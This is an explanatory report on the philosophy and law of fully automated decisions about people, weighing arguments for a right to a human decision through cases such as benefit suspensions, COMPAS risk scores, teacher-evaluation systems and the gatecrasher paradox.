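# Fully Automated Decisions and Individual Rights: When Deciding Without a Human Is Illegitimate

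## What a fully automated decision is, and what makes a decision illegitimate

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people, such as whether to give someone a loan or keep paying them a benefit. Governments and companies long did this with programs whose rules people wrote. Many now use machine learning, in which a computer derives the rules from data.

Most public argument about automated decision systems concerns their errors and biases, but some philosophers and lawyers would object even if the software made no errors. They hold that a decision affecting a person's rights is illegitimate if no human makes it. Others think that a right to a human decision has no sound basis, or that automation is objectionable only where it threatens someone's rights. Jones (2017), in *The right to a human in the loop*, compared the history of data protection in Europe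 and the United States and found two different legal understandings of automation, only one of which gave people a right to human involvement.

A fully automated decision is a decision about a particular person (the decision subject) that takes effect without a human considering that person's case. A decision can be fully automated even though humans built the system that made it. Somebody always wrote the rule or chose the data, and Jones, in another article on automation and law, observed that "humans will always be in the loop". But a programmer who wrote a benefits rule years ago was thinking about a type of case, and had never heard of the person whose payments the rule now stops.

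A decision can be automated in practice even when a human handles the file. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, coined the term "quasi-automation" for systems in which a person merely rubber-stamps what the software produces. One example is a border officer who searches passengers flagged by an algorithm. According to Frontex, the European border agency, a guard has an average of 12 seconds to judge a traveller, and Wagner doubted that officers get much longer to judge an algorithm's output. His criteria for identifying a rubber stamp include the operator's time, training and access to information, and whether the operator overrules the machine with any regularity. Privacy International's *We may challenge consequential decisions* treats a decision as automated in fact if the person making it cannot critically assess a risk score.

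This report therefore treats rubber-stamped decisions as fully automated, even when a person has signed them. Legal definitions can be much narrower. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the European right concerning automated decisions applies to very few of them, because it covers only those made with no human intervention, such as the automatic refusal of a credit application.

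### Three forms of automation

Systems also differ in what they automate. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) distinguish three forms in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness in machine learning.

The oldest kind of automated decision-making is coding an existing rule. An agency already has written conditions for a benefit, and programmers translate them into software. No machine learning is necessary. This makes decisions consistent, because the same facts produce the same result no matter who applies or when. But programmers can mistranslate the policy, and where it is vague they may end up deciding what it means without the authority to do so. Coding also removes the discretion that rules leave a decision-maker to weigh the circumstances of a case. Barocas and colleagues retell an incident from a system that determined whether sick people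 qualified for a state-provided caregiver. When the form asked about foot problems, the assessor entered that the person had none, because the person was an amputee. Anyone considering the purpose of the question would have seen that this answer was absurd, but the form had no place to explain it.

Other systems imitate past human judgments. For example, teachers grade essays without a formula, so a developer trains a model on graded essays to predict the grade a teacher would give. This can smooth out differences between graders, but the model may also reproduce their prejudices while appearing objective, or match their grades using criteria no teacher would accept. Sophisticated vocabulary tends to accompany good writing, so a model that rewards long words can agree with teachers fairly often without checking whether the essay makes sense.

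The most radical form is learning a new rule from data, which Barocas and colleagues call predictive optimization. The decision-maker picks an outcome to predict, called the target, and the computer works out which facts about past people were associated with that outcome and how heavily to weigh each one. A college might predict applicants' grade averages and admit those with the highest predictions. This method provides at least some evidence that the criteria serve a stated aim, which coding a rule or imitating a judge cannot. But decision-makers still make moral choices when they choose the target, and they often settle for whatever target they have data on. Police forces use arrests to stand in for crimes, although many crimes never come to police attention and officers choose whom to arrest.

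Automating how a rule is made is different from automating the decisions made with it. In predictive optimization, a computer makes the rule, but a clerk with a printed scorecard could still apply it by hand. If a judge weighs a machine-learned score against everything else in the file, a human has considered the case, so the decision is not fully automated. When a simple hand-written program stops a pension overnight, the decision is fully automated even though no machine learning is involved.

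Barocas and colleagues reject the common comparison between software and a single human mind, because bureaucracies have traditionally made the decisions in question. They argue that bureaucracies bind their staff to procedures, including requirements to give reasons, chances to correct the record and routes of appeal. Replacing an office with software may remove those protections along with the staff.

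### Five cases

Five cases, in roughly rising order of what the person can lose, serve as tests for everything that follows.

A streaming service recommends a film to a subscriber. A speed camera records a car above the limit, and a computer mails the owner a fine. A lender's software refuses a loan. An agency's software ends a disability benefit that pays for someone's daily care. A defendant stays in jail until trial because of a risk score that no judge weighed.

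The fine and the benefit involve coding an existing rule, though "over the limit" is far easier to code than "unable to work". The film recommendation and the detention rest on predictions. A loan model predicts repayment if it was trained on repayment records, but imitates loan officers if it was trained on their past approvals. The detention case is partly hypothetical, since risk scores in American courts are supposed to inform a judge's decision. But Susienka (2026) writes in *Bearing the Moral Weight* that COMPAS, a commercial program that scores the risk of reoffending, was never meant to stand alone but often has in practice.

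The cases differ in whether the decision could override, deny or withdraw a right, meaning a claim that others have a duty to respect. Nobody has a right to a good film recommendation. Detention takes away liberty, and terminating a benefit withdraws something the law promises to people who meet its conditions. The speeding fine is minor but still engages a right, because people have a claim not to be punished for offences they did not commit. The loan is harder to classify, because hardly anyone thinks an applicant has a right to the bank's money, but the applicant may well have a right not to suffer discrimination or a right that the bank use correct facts. Losing a mortgage can also alter a life in a way that a speeding fine rarely does.

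### Legitimacy is not accuracy, fairness or popularity

A power over someone is legitimate when it is morally permissible to hold and use it. In *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, Stone and Mittelstadt (2024) start by asking why, in a society of free and equal people, some get to make decisions that affect the interests of others. They complain that writers on automated decisions keep answering a different question. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they ask who holds a power, how the holder uses it and for what ends. On their account, legitimacy concerns the "who" question, such as why Magistrate Smith may set bail conditions when a passer-by named Joe may not.

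Their main example is a friend who is bad with money. Suppose you invest well, care about this friend and would manage the friend's finances better. You still have no right to take over the account, because being good at a decision does not entitle you to make it for somebody else. Accuracy, efficiency and fairness describe how a decision-maker uses a power, so they cannot explain why the decision-maker is entitled to it.

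On this ground, Stone and Mittelstadt fault several earlier writers, including Barocas and colleagues, for treating poor accuracy as what makes automation illegitimate. Under that approach, an agency that fixes its error rate will seem to have earned a power nobody gave it. The criticism is sound, but it applies less to Barocas and colleagues than it suggests. They too put legitimacy before fairness, and they note that equalising the error rates of facial analysis across racial groups does not answer someone who objects to the technology's use for oppression.

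Perceived legitimacy, the public's belief that a power is legitimate, is different from actual legitimacy. Sociologists in the tradition of Max Weber usually study perceived legitimacy, which matters in practice because institutions struggle without it. But the public can be wrong, as it was when it regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt expect such mistakes to be especially common with automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, a numerical score looks objective, and the workings are often a trade secret.

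None of this shows that a human must decide. Stone and Mittelstadt worry mainly about new holders of power, such as Northpointe, the company that supplied COMPAS and so gained an influence over detention that had belonged to the state. They allow that a lender or an insurer already authorised by law to make a decision may need no new justification for using software to make it. They examine several possible sources of legitimacy, including the consent of the people affected, and are most hopeful about authorisation through democratic institutions. A parliament could presumably authorise an agency to end disability benefits by computer, and anyone who thinks that would still be illegitimate needs another argument.

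### The argument for a human decision

That argument runs as follows.

1. A decision that puts a person's rights at stake must treat that person as a separate moral agent.
2. Only a moral agent who considers the case can treat the person in that way.
3. A fully automated decision involves no such agent.
4. So a fully automated decision that puts a person's rights at stake is illegitimate.

A moral agent can act for reasons, take responsibility and answer for what it does. "Separate" adds that larger gains to others do not by themselves make up for a loss to this person. Susienka gives a similar, current version of the first two premises. She argues that when someone is given a life sentence or refused life-saving treatment, a person who understands what that means for this particular life should make the decision and communicate it. She thinks this duty remains even if human experts agree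 that the machine got the answer right.

Premise 2 requires more than the presence of a human. A clerk who mails out speeding fines without reading them fails to meet it, just as the computer does.

Premises 1 to 3 establish only that the decision fails to treat someone as it should. To conclude that the decision is illegitimate, one has to add that nobody may hold a power over another person's rights while free to use it without such treatment. Stone and Mittelstadt's scheme allows for this added premise. Using a power well cannot give someone the right to hold it, but a power can come with conditions on its use, and someone who breaks them acts outside the power. Under their scheme, though, calling a decision illegitimate does not settle whether it should be made. They note that apartheid South Africa, a plainly illegitimate regime, could still be right to enforce its law against murder.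 By the same reasoning, a person could accept all four steps and still favour automated detention if it kept enough innocent people out of jail.

Opponents dispute different parts of the argument. Anyone who thinks that institutions owe people only the best available decision rejects premise 1. Lobel leans toward this view in *Automation Rights* (2024). She finds it perverse that lawmakers press hardest for a human where the stakes are highest, given the evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport.

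More critics reject premise 2. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, objected that no jurisdiction had said precisely what such a right involves. He proposed instead a "well-calibrated" machine decision, tested for accuracy and designed to meet the demands of due process, privacy and equality. Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, concludes that the right has failed to secure accurate decisions or protect dignity, and wants the law to foster human agency by other means. *The Right to AI* (2025) starts from respect for moral agency, much as premise 1 does, but proposes to secure it through public participation in designing and governing AI. If any of these critics is right, an institution can respect people through the way it builds and runs a system, without having a person review each case.

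Premise 3 would fail if the software were a moral agent. Susienka grants that AI systems pursue goals and respond to their surroundings, but denies that they can take responsibility for a judgment. She adds that even a machine that could do so would lack the obligations that a judge has to a defendant or a doctor has to a patient. Someone who objects that the designers are the missing agents would have to claim that considering a type of case in advance is enough, because the designers did not consider this person's case. That claim disputes premise 2.

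The argument applies only where a right is at stake. It neither approves nor condemns the film recommendation, and people who object to automation only where it threatens rights can accept every step. The argument is also stronger against some outcomes of a system than others. Software that ends a disability benefit takes something from the claimant, which software that renews one does not. *AllotNet* (2026), a proposal for allocating humanitarian aid, includes a similar asymmetry as a design rule. The system may line up cases for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own".

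Many defenders of human decisions object to full automation when the stakes are high, instead of whenever a right is affected. Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases, and *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) names credit, healthcare, employment, criminal justice and essential services as areas not to leave entirely to machines. The two approaches give different results for the speeding fine, which affects a right but has low stakes. The four steps apply to the fine as fully as they apply to automated detention, so a defender has to accept that both are illegitimate or weaken premise 1.

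## Treating people as separate persons and as moral agents

Premise 1 of that argument requires that a decision treat someone as a separate moral agent. This combines the separateness of persons, which political philosophers have used to object to adding up gains and losses across a population, with respect for a person as an agent who can follow rules and answer for breaking them. A state could honour either idea and neglect the other. It might refuse to sacrifice anyone for the general good but judge people by secret rules, or publish clear rules but let a few people suffer unjustly to save everyone else a little money.

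### Adding up gains and losses

Classical utilitarians hold that the right policy is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction. Rawls (1999) argued in *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, that they apply reasoning that suits one person's life to a whole society, as if its members were a single person. Justice then becomes a matter of "efficient administration". He concluded that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons".

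In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick illustrated the objection with a trip to the dentist. People put up with pain there to avoid worse pain later, and the person who suffers is also the one who benefits. But society is not a single person, so if officials harm one citizen to help others, that citizen "does not get some overbalancing good from his sacrifice". Nozick therefore treated rights as side constraints, which limit what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, even reducing the total number of rights violations.

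Suppose a benefits agency has 10,000 claimants, 200 of whom are committing fraud. Its software scores every claimant and stops payments to anyone who scores above a threshold. The agency estimates that each fraud it misses costs £3,000 and each wrongful suspension costs £300, and it is choosing between two thresholds.

| | Threshold A | Threshold B |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds caught | 160 | 120 |
| Frauds missed | 40 | 80 |
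| Honest claimants suspended | 490 | 98 |
| Cost of missed frauds | £120,000 | £240,000 |
| Cost of wrongful suspensions | £147,000 | £29,400 |
| Total cost | £267,000 | £269,400 |

Threshold A is £2,400 cheaper, so an agency that minimises total cost will choose it. The agency will then suspend 392 more honest people than under B, and about three in four of the people it suspends will be honest.

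The agency may have priced a wrongful suspension too low. The two thresholds break even at about £306, so a price of £310 would reverse its choice. But the agency would still be weighing savings to some people against losses to others, which is what Rawls and Nozick object to, and a slightly higher cost of fraud would make it choose threshold A again. Catching the 40 extra frauds saves £120,000, or 12 pence each if a million taxpayers share it. An honest claimant who loses £300 and falls behind on the rent gets nothing comparable in return, and no single taxpayer has a complaint nearly as serious.

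The philosopher Thomas Nagel disagreed with Nozick, pointing out in *Libertarianism Without Foundations* (1981) that people can weigh one person's loss against other people's gains without believing in a "social entity". They only need to believe, as most people do, that harming ten people is worse than harming one of them to the same degree. Critics of threshold A rely on this belief when they complain about 392 additional victims, because that number is also a sum across people.

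Separateness can be compatible with Nagel's point if it forbids only some kinds of adding. It could allow us to count how many people suffer the same wrong, but forbid letting many trivial savings outweigh a serious wrong to one person. In *Philosophical foundations for digital ethics and AI Ethics*, Hanna and Kazim (2021) present a Kantian theory with roughly this structure. They accept that saving two lives is twice as good as saving one, but deny that any amount of money equals the value of a person. They take this from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished things with a price, which can be exchanged for an equivalent, from persons, who have dignity and no equivalent.

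The separateness of persons rules out deciding by the total alone, but it leaves open how many wrongful suspensions an agency may risk and what it owes to the people it suspends by mistake. Threshold B also stops the payments of 98 honest people to catch people committing fraud. If no honest person may ever bear such a loss, both thresholds are wrong, and so is any fraud control by human investigators, who make mistakes too. Nozick's version of the principle would remove the problem by abolishing the benefit, since he opposed taxing some citizens to support others. Rawls did not, and *The Separateness of Persons and Liberal Theory* attributes this difference to their views about which aspects of personhood matter morally.

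It is also hard to see what this has to do with automation. An official who works through a printed list of scores and stops payments to everyone above threshold A will suspend the same 490 honest people. Programmers can build in a limit on wrongful suspensions and refuse to loosen it to save money. In both cases someone chose the threshold beforehand, and whether the claimants are respected as separate persons depends on that choice.

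Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020), in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, use the word "herding" for merging individuals' interests into those of a group. They expect herding to be pervasive in algorithmic systems, which do not account for the separateness of persons unless someone makes them do so. For example, Uber's software sends some drivers along routes that help the company learn about a city. They compare these drivers to ants exploring for a colony, but note that ants, unlike the drivers, share in the benefits. They stop short of saying that Uber acts wrongly, because it does not hold any driver responsible for what the group did.

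Tennessee required schools to evaluate teachers with test scores, but about half of the teachers taught subjects without a test, so schools gave them a score for the school as a whole. Teresa Wagner taught physical education and Jennifer Braeuner taught art. When their schools' scores fell from the best possible to the worst possible, Wagner lost a bonus and Braeuner could no longer be considered for tenure, although observers still rated both teachers' lessons as excellent. The policy clearly failed to treat teachers as separate persons, but the legislature and the schools needed only an average that anyone could calculate by hand. Rubel and colleagues call this failure herding and also find it in the rationing of healthcare by cost-effectiveness, which does not depend on automation either.

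Computers make it easy to apply a bad threshold to 10,000 people overnight, while an official who had to open each file might balk at applying it to the five-hundredth honest claimant. This is a reason to worry about automation in practice, but it does not support premise 2, that only a moral agent who considers the case can treat someone as a separate person. People who design a rule can take separateness into account before any case arises.

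### Respect for a responsible agent

Kant's best-known statement of respect for persons is that we must treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. A customer uses a plumber as a means to a working tap, but not merely as a means, because the plumber agreed to the job and can refuse the next one. Deceiving the plumber about the pay would be different, because it would bypass the plumber's judgement about whether to take the work.

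The formula does not fit the wrongly suspended claimants very well, because the agency has disregarded them rather than used them. Stopping their payments does nothing to catch anyone else, and the agency would be better off if the software had never flagged them. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gives a more helpful account of what respect requires of officials who apply rules to people.

In a passage from *The Morality of Law*, reprinted in Catholic University's *Lon Fuller on "The View of Man Implicit in Legal Morality"*, Fuller argued that governing people by rules commits a government to assuming that they can understand the rules, follow them and answer for their failures. Judging people by unpublished or retrospective laws, or ordering them to do the impossible, is therefore an affront to their "dignity as a responsible agent", because it shows indifference to their power to direct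 their own conduct. If officials abandon the assumption altogether, Fuller wrote, "we no longer judge a man, we act upon him".

The speed camera does well on this test. The limit is on a sign, drivers can obey it, and the fine follows from what a driver did. No human considers the case, yet the system treats drivers as people who can follow a rule. A loan officer who turns applicants down on a private hunch does worse, despite being human, because the applicants had no way to know what the officer wanted from them. Software that ends a disability benefit does well if it applies a published condition that the claimant had every chance to meet, but badly if it responds to a pattern in the data that nobody has stated as a rule.

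Detention before trial is the hardest of the five cases for Fuller. The court locks defendants up because of what they may do later, not as punishment for breaking a rule. That looks much more like acting upon a person than judging one. But a judge who detains someone as dangerous without using any software does the same thing. Fuller's idea distinguishes good rules from bad ones and judging from managing, and neither distinction matches the one between human and automated decisions.

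### What a person could reasonably endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Respecting Persons, What We Owe Them*, turn respect for agents into a test for particular systems. They draw on Kant, Rawls and T. M. Scanlon. Scanlon held that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Their Reasonable Endorsement Test permits an action only if it falls under principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse.

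The word "reasonably" matters here. People can endorse a principle that disadvantages them because it fits their values or sets fair terms for living with others. A lazy teacher may hate the idea of evaluation, but cannot reasonably object to every system that would identify lazy teachers. Someone who rejects an arrangement also has to consider whether the alternatives would burden other people at least as much. The test therefore respects the separateness of persons, since an arrangement must be justifiable to each individual and the total across people has no independent weight.

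Rubel and colleagues' main case is IMPACT, a teacher-evaluation system that Washington, DC developed from 2007 to identify and remove ineffective teachers. The city dismissed roughly the lowest-scoring 2 percent of teachers in 2010 and 5 percent in 2011. A large part of many scores came from a value-added model, a statistical method that tries to isolate one teacher's contribution to pupils' results on annual tests. Rubel and colleagues grant that the city had a decent argument for IMPACT, since a formula's scores don't depend on whether the head likes a teacher, and pupils benefit if bad teachers leave. But they give four reasons why teachers could not reasonably endorse it.

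Teachers' value-added scores were unreliable. The American Statistical Association warned that teachers account for only about 1 to 14 percent of the variation in test scores, and that rankings are unstable even with several years of data because the margins of error are so large. Evaluators asked to film the lessons of Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, as an example to others. In the same year, her value-added score lowered her overall rating to average.

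Teachers were also penalized for things outside their control. In the poorest of the city's eight wards, 88 percent of pupils came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest, and hungry or homeless children learn less from the same lesson. The condition that rules this out, which the authors call responsibility, is separate from reliability. A perfectly accurate measure of learning would still give a low score to a teacher whose classroom had no air conditioning. The condition also covers things that teachers could do but shouldn't be expected to do, such as repairing the air conditioner themselves.

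A low score could end a teacher's career. If the city had sent the same flawed scores privately, as feedback with no effect on their jobs, teachers might well have accepted them.

The fourth condition, relative burden, concerns how a system's burdens are distributed. IMPACT seems to have burdened schools in the poorest wards most, and minority teachers were more likely to work there. An uneven burden counts against a system when it is arbitrary, reflects a morally unjustifiable distinction, or adds to a disadvantage that the more burdened group already has.

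The case against IMPACT is persuasive, but the test relies heavily on judgement. Rubel and colleagues say they can give no general account of what is reasonable to ask of someone. In their 2020 article, they also accept that teachers could agree to lose their jobs because the local population had shrunk, although teachers are hardly responsible for that. The test also requires comparing IMPACT with alternatives that have their own flaws. Head teachers who observe classes make mistakes and have favourites, and children have grounds for complaint if a school keeps someone who cannot teach. IMPACT fails the test because the city could have used the scores more cautiously, but it would be harder to condemn if every alternative were worse.

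A dispute in Houston illustrates both ideas in this section. The school district used a similar system, called EVAAS, and a court found that its scores were the only basis for dismissing certain teachers. The district refused to correct clerical mistakes in a teacher's score. It explained publicly that a correction would require paying to rerun the analysis for the whole district, and could change every other teacher's report. So a teacher with a wrong score had to keep it because correcting it was inconvenient for everybody else. No one could reasonably endorse that, and no amount of money saved compensates the teacher.

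The test applies whether or not a human made the decision. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to crimes connected with a drive-by shooting, and the judge who sentenced him had a COMPAS risk report. Rubel and colleagues think that this use of COMPAS wronged him, even if he would have received the same sentence without it. Northpointe's own researchers put the program's accuracy at about 68 percent, and its questionnaire includes questions about whether the defendant's parents separated and whether a relative was ever arrested. The decision fails the test even though a judge chose the sentence. Rubel and colleagues find it more plausible that an offender could endorse COMPAS for its intended purposes, such as deciding who would benefit from drug treatment, because the stakes are lower.

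Rubel and colleagues also describe an imaginary program that they would probably allow, even where the stakes are higher. They start with a simplified version of COMPAS that sorts 300 Black and 150 white defendants. It wrongly labels 40 of the Black defendants (about 13 percent) and 10 of the white ones (about 7 percent) as high risk, partly because the police search Black people more often. In a second version, the police do not discriminate and the program mislabels 13 percent of both groups. Rubel and colleagues see no obvious objection to the second version, provided that the justice system has sensible penalties. It would wrongly label 60 people instead of 50, so a utilitarian who looked only at errors would prefer the first. Relative burden explains the difference, since in the first version the errors fall mainly on people whom the police already treat worse.

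Threshold A clearly fails the test. Three-quarters of the people it cuts off have done nothing wrong, and some of them depend on the money for daily care. Most claimants could probably accept the same threshold if a score above it led only to a letter asking for a document while payments continued. Even the speed camera needs an adjustment, because the computer fines the owner, who may not have been driving. The conditions are presented as necessary but not sufficient, so a defender of human decisions could add that nobody could reasonably endorse losing something important when no person has considered their case. But this added condition restates premise 2 and needs its own supporting reason.

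### Treating people as objects

*'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018) reports a laboratory study in which participants thought aloud about algorithmic decisions. Many reacted first to the indignity or weirdness of a machine deciding about a person. One called it impersonal, and another complained that "there's no sense of negotiation". These reactions are evidence only of whether people see such decisions as legitimate, but they resemble an argument lawyers and philosophers make about dignity.

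German constitutional law has an unusually developed version of this idea in the object formula, under which the state violates human dignity if it makes a person a mere object of its action. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) traces the formula to a 1969 ruling on the microcensus, a compulsory household survey. The Federal Constitutional Court held that the state may not register and catalogue people in their entire personality, as though taking an inventory of things.

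Orwat, Bareis and colleagues (2022), in *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making*, apply the formula to automated classification. They argue that sorting people into categories built from data about others treats each person as an object, because the software ignores what is particular to that person and the institution uses it for its own efficiency. They add that the European right concerning automated decisions was originally meant to protect people from this treatment.

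The argument is weakest where it moves from ignoring most facts about a person to treating that person as an object. A speed camera records only a number plate and a speed, and drivers would hardly feel more respected if it also recorded facts about their characters. The 1969 ruling is awkward for critics of automation because the court worried that the state would know too much about its citizens, while critics of automated classification object that institutions consider too little. An agency that collected more data in order to treat each claimant as an individual would come closer to the inventory that the court condemned.

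Susienka better explains what is missing. She says that outsourcing a grave decision denies someone recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for giving someone's personhood proper weight when deciding how to act. Software can store the fact that a claimant is a person, but on her view it cannot appreciate what that means. Susienka argues that the people who hand the decision over also lose something, because they stop using their capacity for moral judgement and taking responsibility for their society. Her account explains why a correct decision could still be disrespectful. It also places the disrespect in the people who delegated the decision, which makes sense because a program without attitudes cannot hold anyone in contempt.

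One objection is that bureaucracies did all this long before computers. The microcensus, for example, used officials and questionnaires. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons, cites the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman's view that moral standards are irrelevant to the technical success of a bureaucracy, whose staff learn to think of morality as being efficient and diligent. Critics of automation largely accept this point. Orwat thinks that applying group information to individuals is ethically problematic whether people or algorithms do it, and Orwat and colleagues accept that human decision-makers who work with personal data also treat people as numbers. They say full automation differs in that usually nothing else about the person is considered.

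The difference between a clerk and software is real but smaller than it sounds. A clerk can notice that an applicant has no feet even though the form records no foot problems. But the clerk may be forbidden to act on this, or too busy to notice, and then the applicant is no better off than with software. The reply therefore does not refute premise 2, which already implies that a clerk who never considers the case acts wrongly, but it does show how much the premise covers. Anyone who accepts the premise for every right must also object to much ordinary paper administration, and cannot present automation as a new kind of wrong.

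It also matters how much of the decision process one considers. Wolfram Höfling, a German constitutional scholar cited by Orwat, would ask whether other safeguards still secure someone's standing as a subject when a relationship of dependence has objectified them. A claimant who can speak to someone before the money stops is in a different position from one who finds an empty bank account, even if the same program flagged them both. The law professor Cary Coglianese thinks that people facing life-altering decisions deserve to have real humans listen to them. But according to Penn Today's *The right to human empathy in an automated state*, he also argues that well-planned automation could make dealing with government "more humane, not less". An agency could let software renew straightforward benefits so that its staff have time to sit down with people who are about to lose theirs. A defender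 of premise 2 would consider that enough only if the person listening could still change the decision.

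## Judging an individual by statistics about others

A risk score is built from facts about other people. A program rates a defendant as likely to reoffend because past defendants with similar records often did. Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, sets out the inference: this person has feature G, and some proportion of people with G turned out to have F, so we should be about that confident that this person has F. Better data can remove errors and biases from the tool, but this person's treatment will still depend on what other people did.

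Many people think that judging someone by statistics about others violates that person's claim to be treated as an individual. If it does, and only a human can satisfy that claim, then defenders of human decisions have the missing reason for premise 2.

### What the claim could mean

In *Differences That Make a Difference*, Hinsch imagines an ambitious woman whose employer hesitates to promote her because women of her age have more often left careers for family reasons. She may object, "Don't judge me by my group!" On the simplest reading, her objection rules out all use of group statistics, which would also stop a doctor from choosing a drug because it worked for other patients. Jorgensen doubts that respect requires us to treat each person as a completely new case. She also denies that the point is to make treatment more personal, since a program with hundreds of variables can tailor a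 criminal sentence more finely than broad sentencing categories do.

The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed nearly the opposite view, that you treat someone as an individual if you use all the relevant information reasonably available to you, statistical or not. Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, apply this definition to a college official who discards Muhammad's application because his name suggests a racial group with a higher crime rate. The official's fault is relying on the statistic alone when Muhammad's CV is also available.

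An agency can make its software meet this definition fairly easily by linking more databases. Benjamin Eidelson, a law professor, objects that the definition treats a particular wrong as a breach of a general duty to be careful with evidence. A geologist who misclassifies a rock after a hasty look also breaches that duty, without wronging the rock.

*Treating People as Individuals* (Eidelson 2013) connects the claim with autonomy instead, an idea Eidelson developed in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*. He argues that people are individuals in a morally important sense because they partly make their own lives, so anyone who judges them must give reasonable weight to relevant, available evidence of their choices. He compares ignoring those choices to judging a work of art while disregarding everything the artist did to the materials. In one of his examples, bar examiners reject an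 applicant over an old criminal record despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation.

Eidelson does not ask anyone to ignore true and relevant facts, even about race. In his view, a college that knows racial bias has lowered some applicants' results may have to consider race to see what those applicants achieved. Munch and Knudsen reply that someone can disregard a person's autonomy while still recognizing their individuality. Wrongfully locking someone up disregards that person's autonomy, but the jailer may know who the prisoner is and what the prisoner has chosen. Munch and Knudsen would rather require us to notice people's agency, including what people do together as members of a group.

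Suppose a borrower went bankrupt at 19 and has paid every bill in the ten years since. A ban on group statistics would stop the lender from considering how often other bankrupts default. Lippert-Rasmussen would have the lender use that figure along with all the other evidence. Eidelson would also allow the figure, but he would insist that the lender take the ten years of paid bills into account. None of these three positions requires a person to make the decision, and a lender could easily program a computer to count paid bills. Eidelson's is the hardest to automate, because the same entry in a record can reflect very different choices. A gap in employment might mean that someone was fired for theft or that they gave up work to nurse a parent.

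### The gatecrashers

The best-known test of whether statistics about others can ever be enough to hold someone liable comes from Cohen (1977), in *The Probable and the Provable*. The organisers of a rodeo know that 499 people paid, but they count 1,000 in the seats. They issued no tickets, and nobody can say whether a spectator called A paid or climbed the fence. Since 501 of the 1,000 did not pay, the probability that A did not pay is 50.1 percent. Claimants in civil cases normally win if their claim is more likely true than false, so the organisers should, it seems, win against A. Cohen later wrote that "our intuitions of justice revolt" against this. According to *Statistical evidence and the problem of specification* (2021), philosophers and lawyers have written hundreds of articles about such evidence, almost all focused on his example.

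The narrow margin explains only part of the reaction. If a court heard witnesses on both sides and found the organisers' witnesses very slightly more believable, the organisers would win and few people would object. But the evidence against A applies equally to every other spectator. The organisers could sue all 1,000 and win every time, so the 499 who had already paid would have to pay again.

Stronger statistics would reduce the number of mistakes. If 990 of the 1,000 had not paid, suing everyone would wrong 10 people instead of 499. *The Death of the Legal Subject* (Geddes, 2022) argues that the objection remains even when 99 percent of a concert's audience has no ticket. Someone who bought a ticket is still liable because of what strangers did, so buying it made no difference. People who expect to lose in court whether or not they pay also have less reason to pay.

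Geddes then compares two kinds of evidence with the same probability. In both cases, a ride-sharing car hits a pedestrian. In the first, a witness who is right 80 percent of the time says it was an Uber. In the second, there is no witness, but 80 percent of the ride-sharing cars in the area are Ubers. The witness seems a better basis for liability. If courts relied on market share, Uber would pay for accidents that Lyft's drivers caused, and Lyft would have little incentive to improve its safety record. The witness's report depends on which car was there, while the market share would be the same either way.

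Incentives give legislators a good reason to avoid such rules, but they cannot be the whole explanation. A single surprise lawsuit against A would hardly change how anyone behaves at future rodeos, and it would still seem unjust to A.

Jorgensen offers another explanation. Before harming someone, we need resilient confidence, meaning that further information would be unlikely to bring it below the required level. Suppose a witness who is right 90 percent of the time testifies that A paid. At the rodeo, the probability that A did not pay falls from 50.1 percent to about 10 percent, which is too low to hold A liable. At the concert, it falls only from 99 percent to about 92 percent. The stronger statistic is therefore more resilient, at least against ordinary testimony. But this does little for A if A paid, found a good witness and still lost because most of the audience did not pay.

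Real risk scores can be much weaker evidence than either statistic. Jorgensen cites an audit of COMPAS in which only 20 percent of the people rated as likely to be rearrested for a violent crime actually were. On the figures alone, the case that A cheated the rodeo is stronger than the case that any one of those people would be rearrested for a violent crime.

The fault in these cases does not depend on whether a machine makes the decision. A human judge who ruled against A because of the attendance figures would wrong A just as much. The speed camera involves no human judgement, but it avoids the problem because it measures the speed of the particular car.

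### Individual justice and human judgement

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve individual justice, by which he means assessing each case on its own merits, without comparing it to previous cases or generalising from them. A machine-learning model generalises from the cases in its training data. Software with hand-written rules applies generalisations that its programmer made in advance about a whole type of case.

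Binns distinguishes individual justice from consistency and from fairness or non-discrimination. Software that treats the amputee like anyone else who gave the same answers on the form is consistent, and this consistency produces the injustice. An agency could also equalise its error rates across racial groups without learning anything more about any claimant.

These kinds of justice can conflict. An official who makes an exception for one claimant treats that person differently from another who gave the same answers on the form, and officials may make exceptions more readily for people like themselves. Binns also warns that institutions may apply human judgement unevenly. For example, if a bank had staff read applications for large mortgages but let software refuse small loans, only its richer customers would get individual justice.

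The obvious objection is that humans generalise too. The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer defended this point in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). One of his examples was the rule that American airline pilots had to retire at 60. Even testing each pilot's health and reflexes relies on generalisation, because the examiner has to infer how a pilot will fly from how other pilots with similar results have flown. Likewise, a judge who trusts a calm witness draws on experience of other calm witnesses. Hinsch agrees that profiling is a universal feature of human thinking, and adds that a programmed profile is easier to monitor than someone's intuition.

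The objection is especially strong for predictions. Nobody can witness a crime that has not happened, so a judge who detains a defendant as dangerous must rely on some generalisation about how similar people behave.

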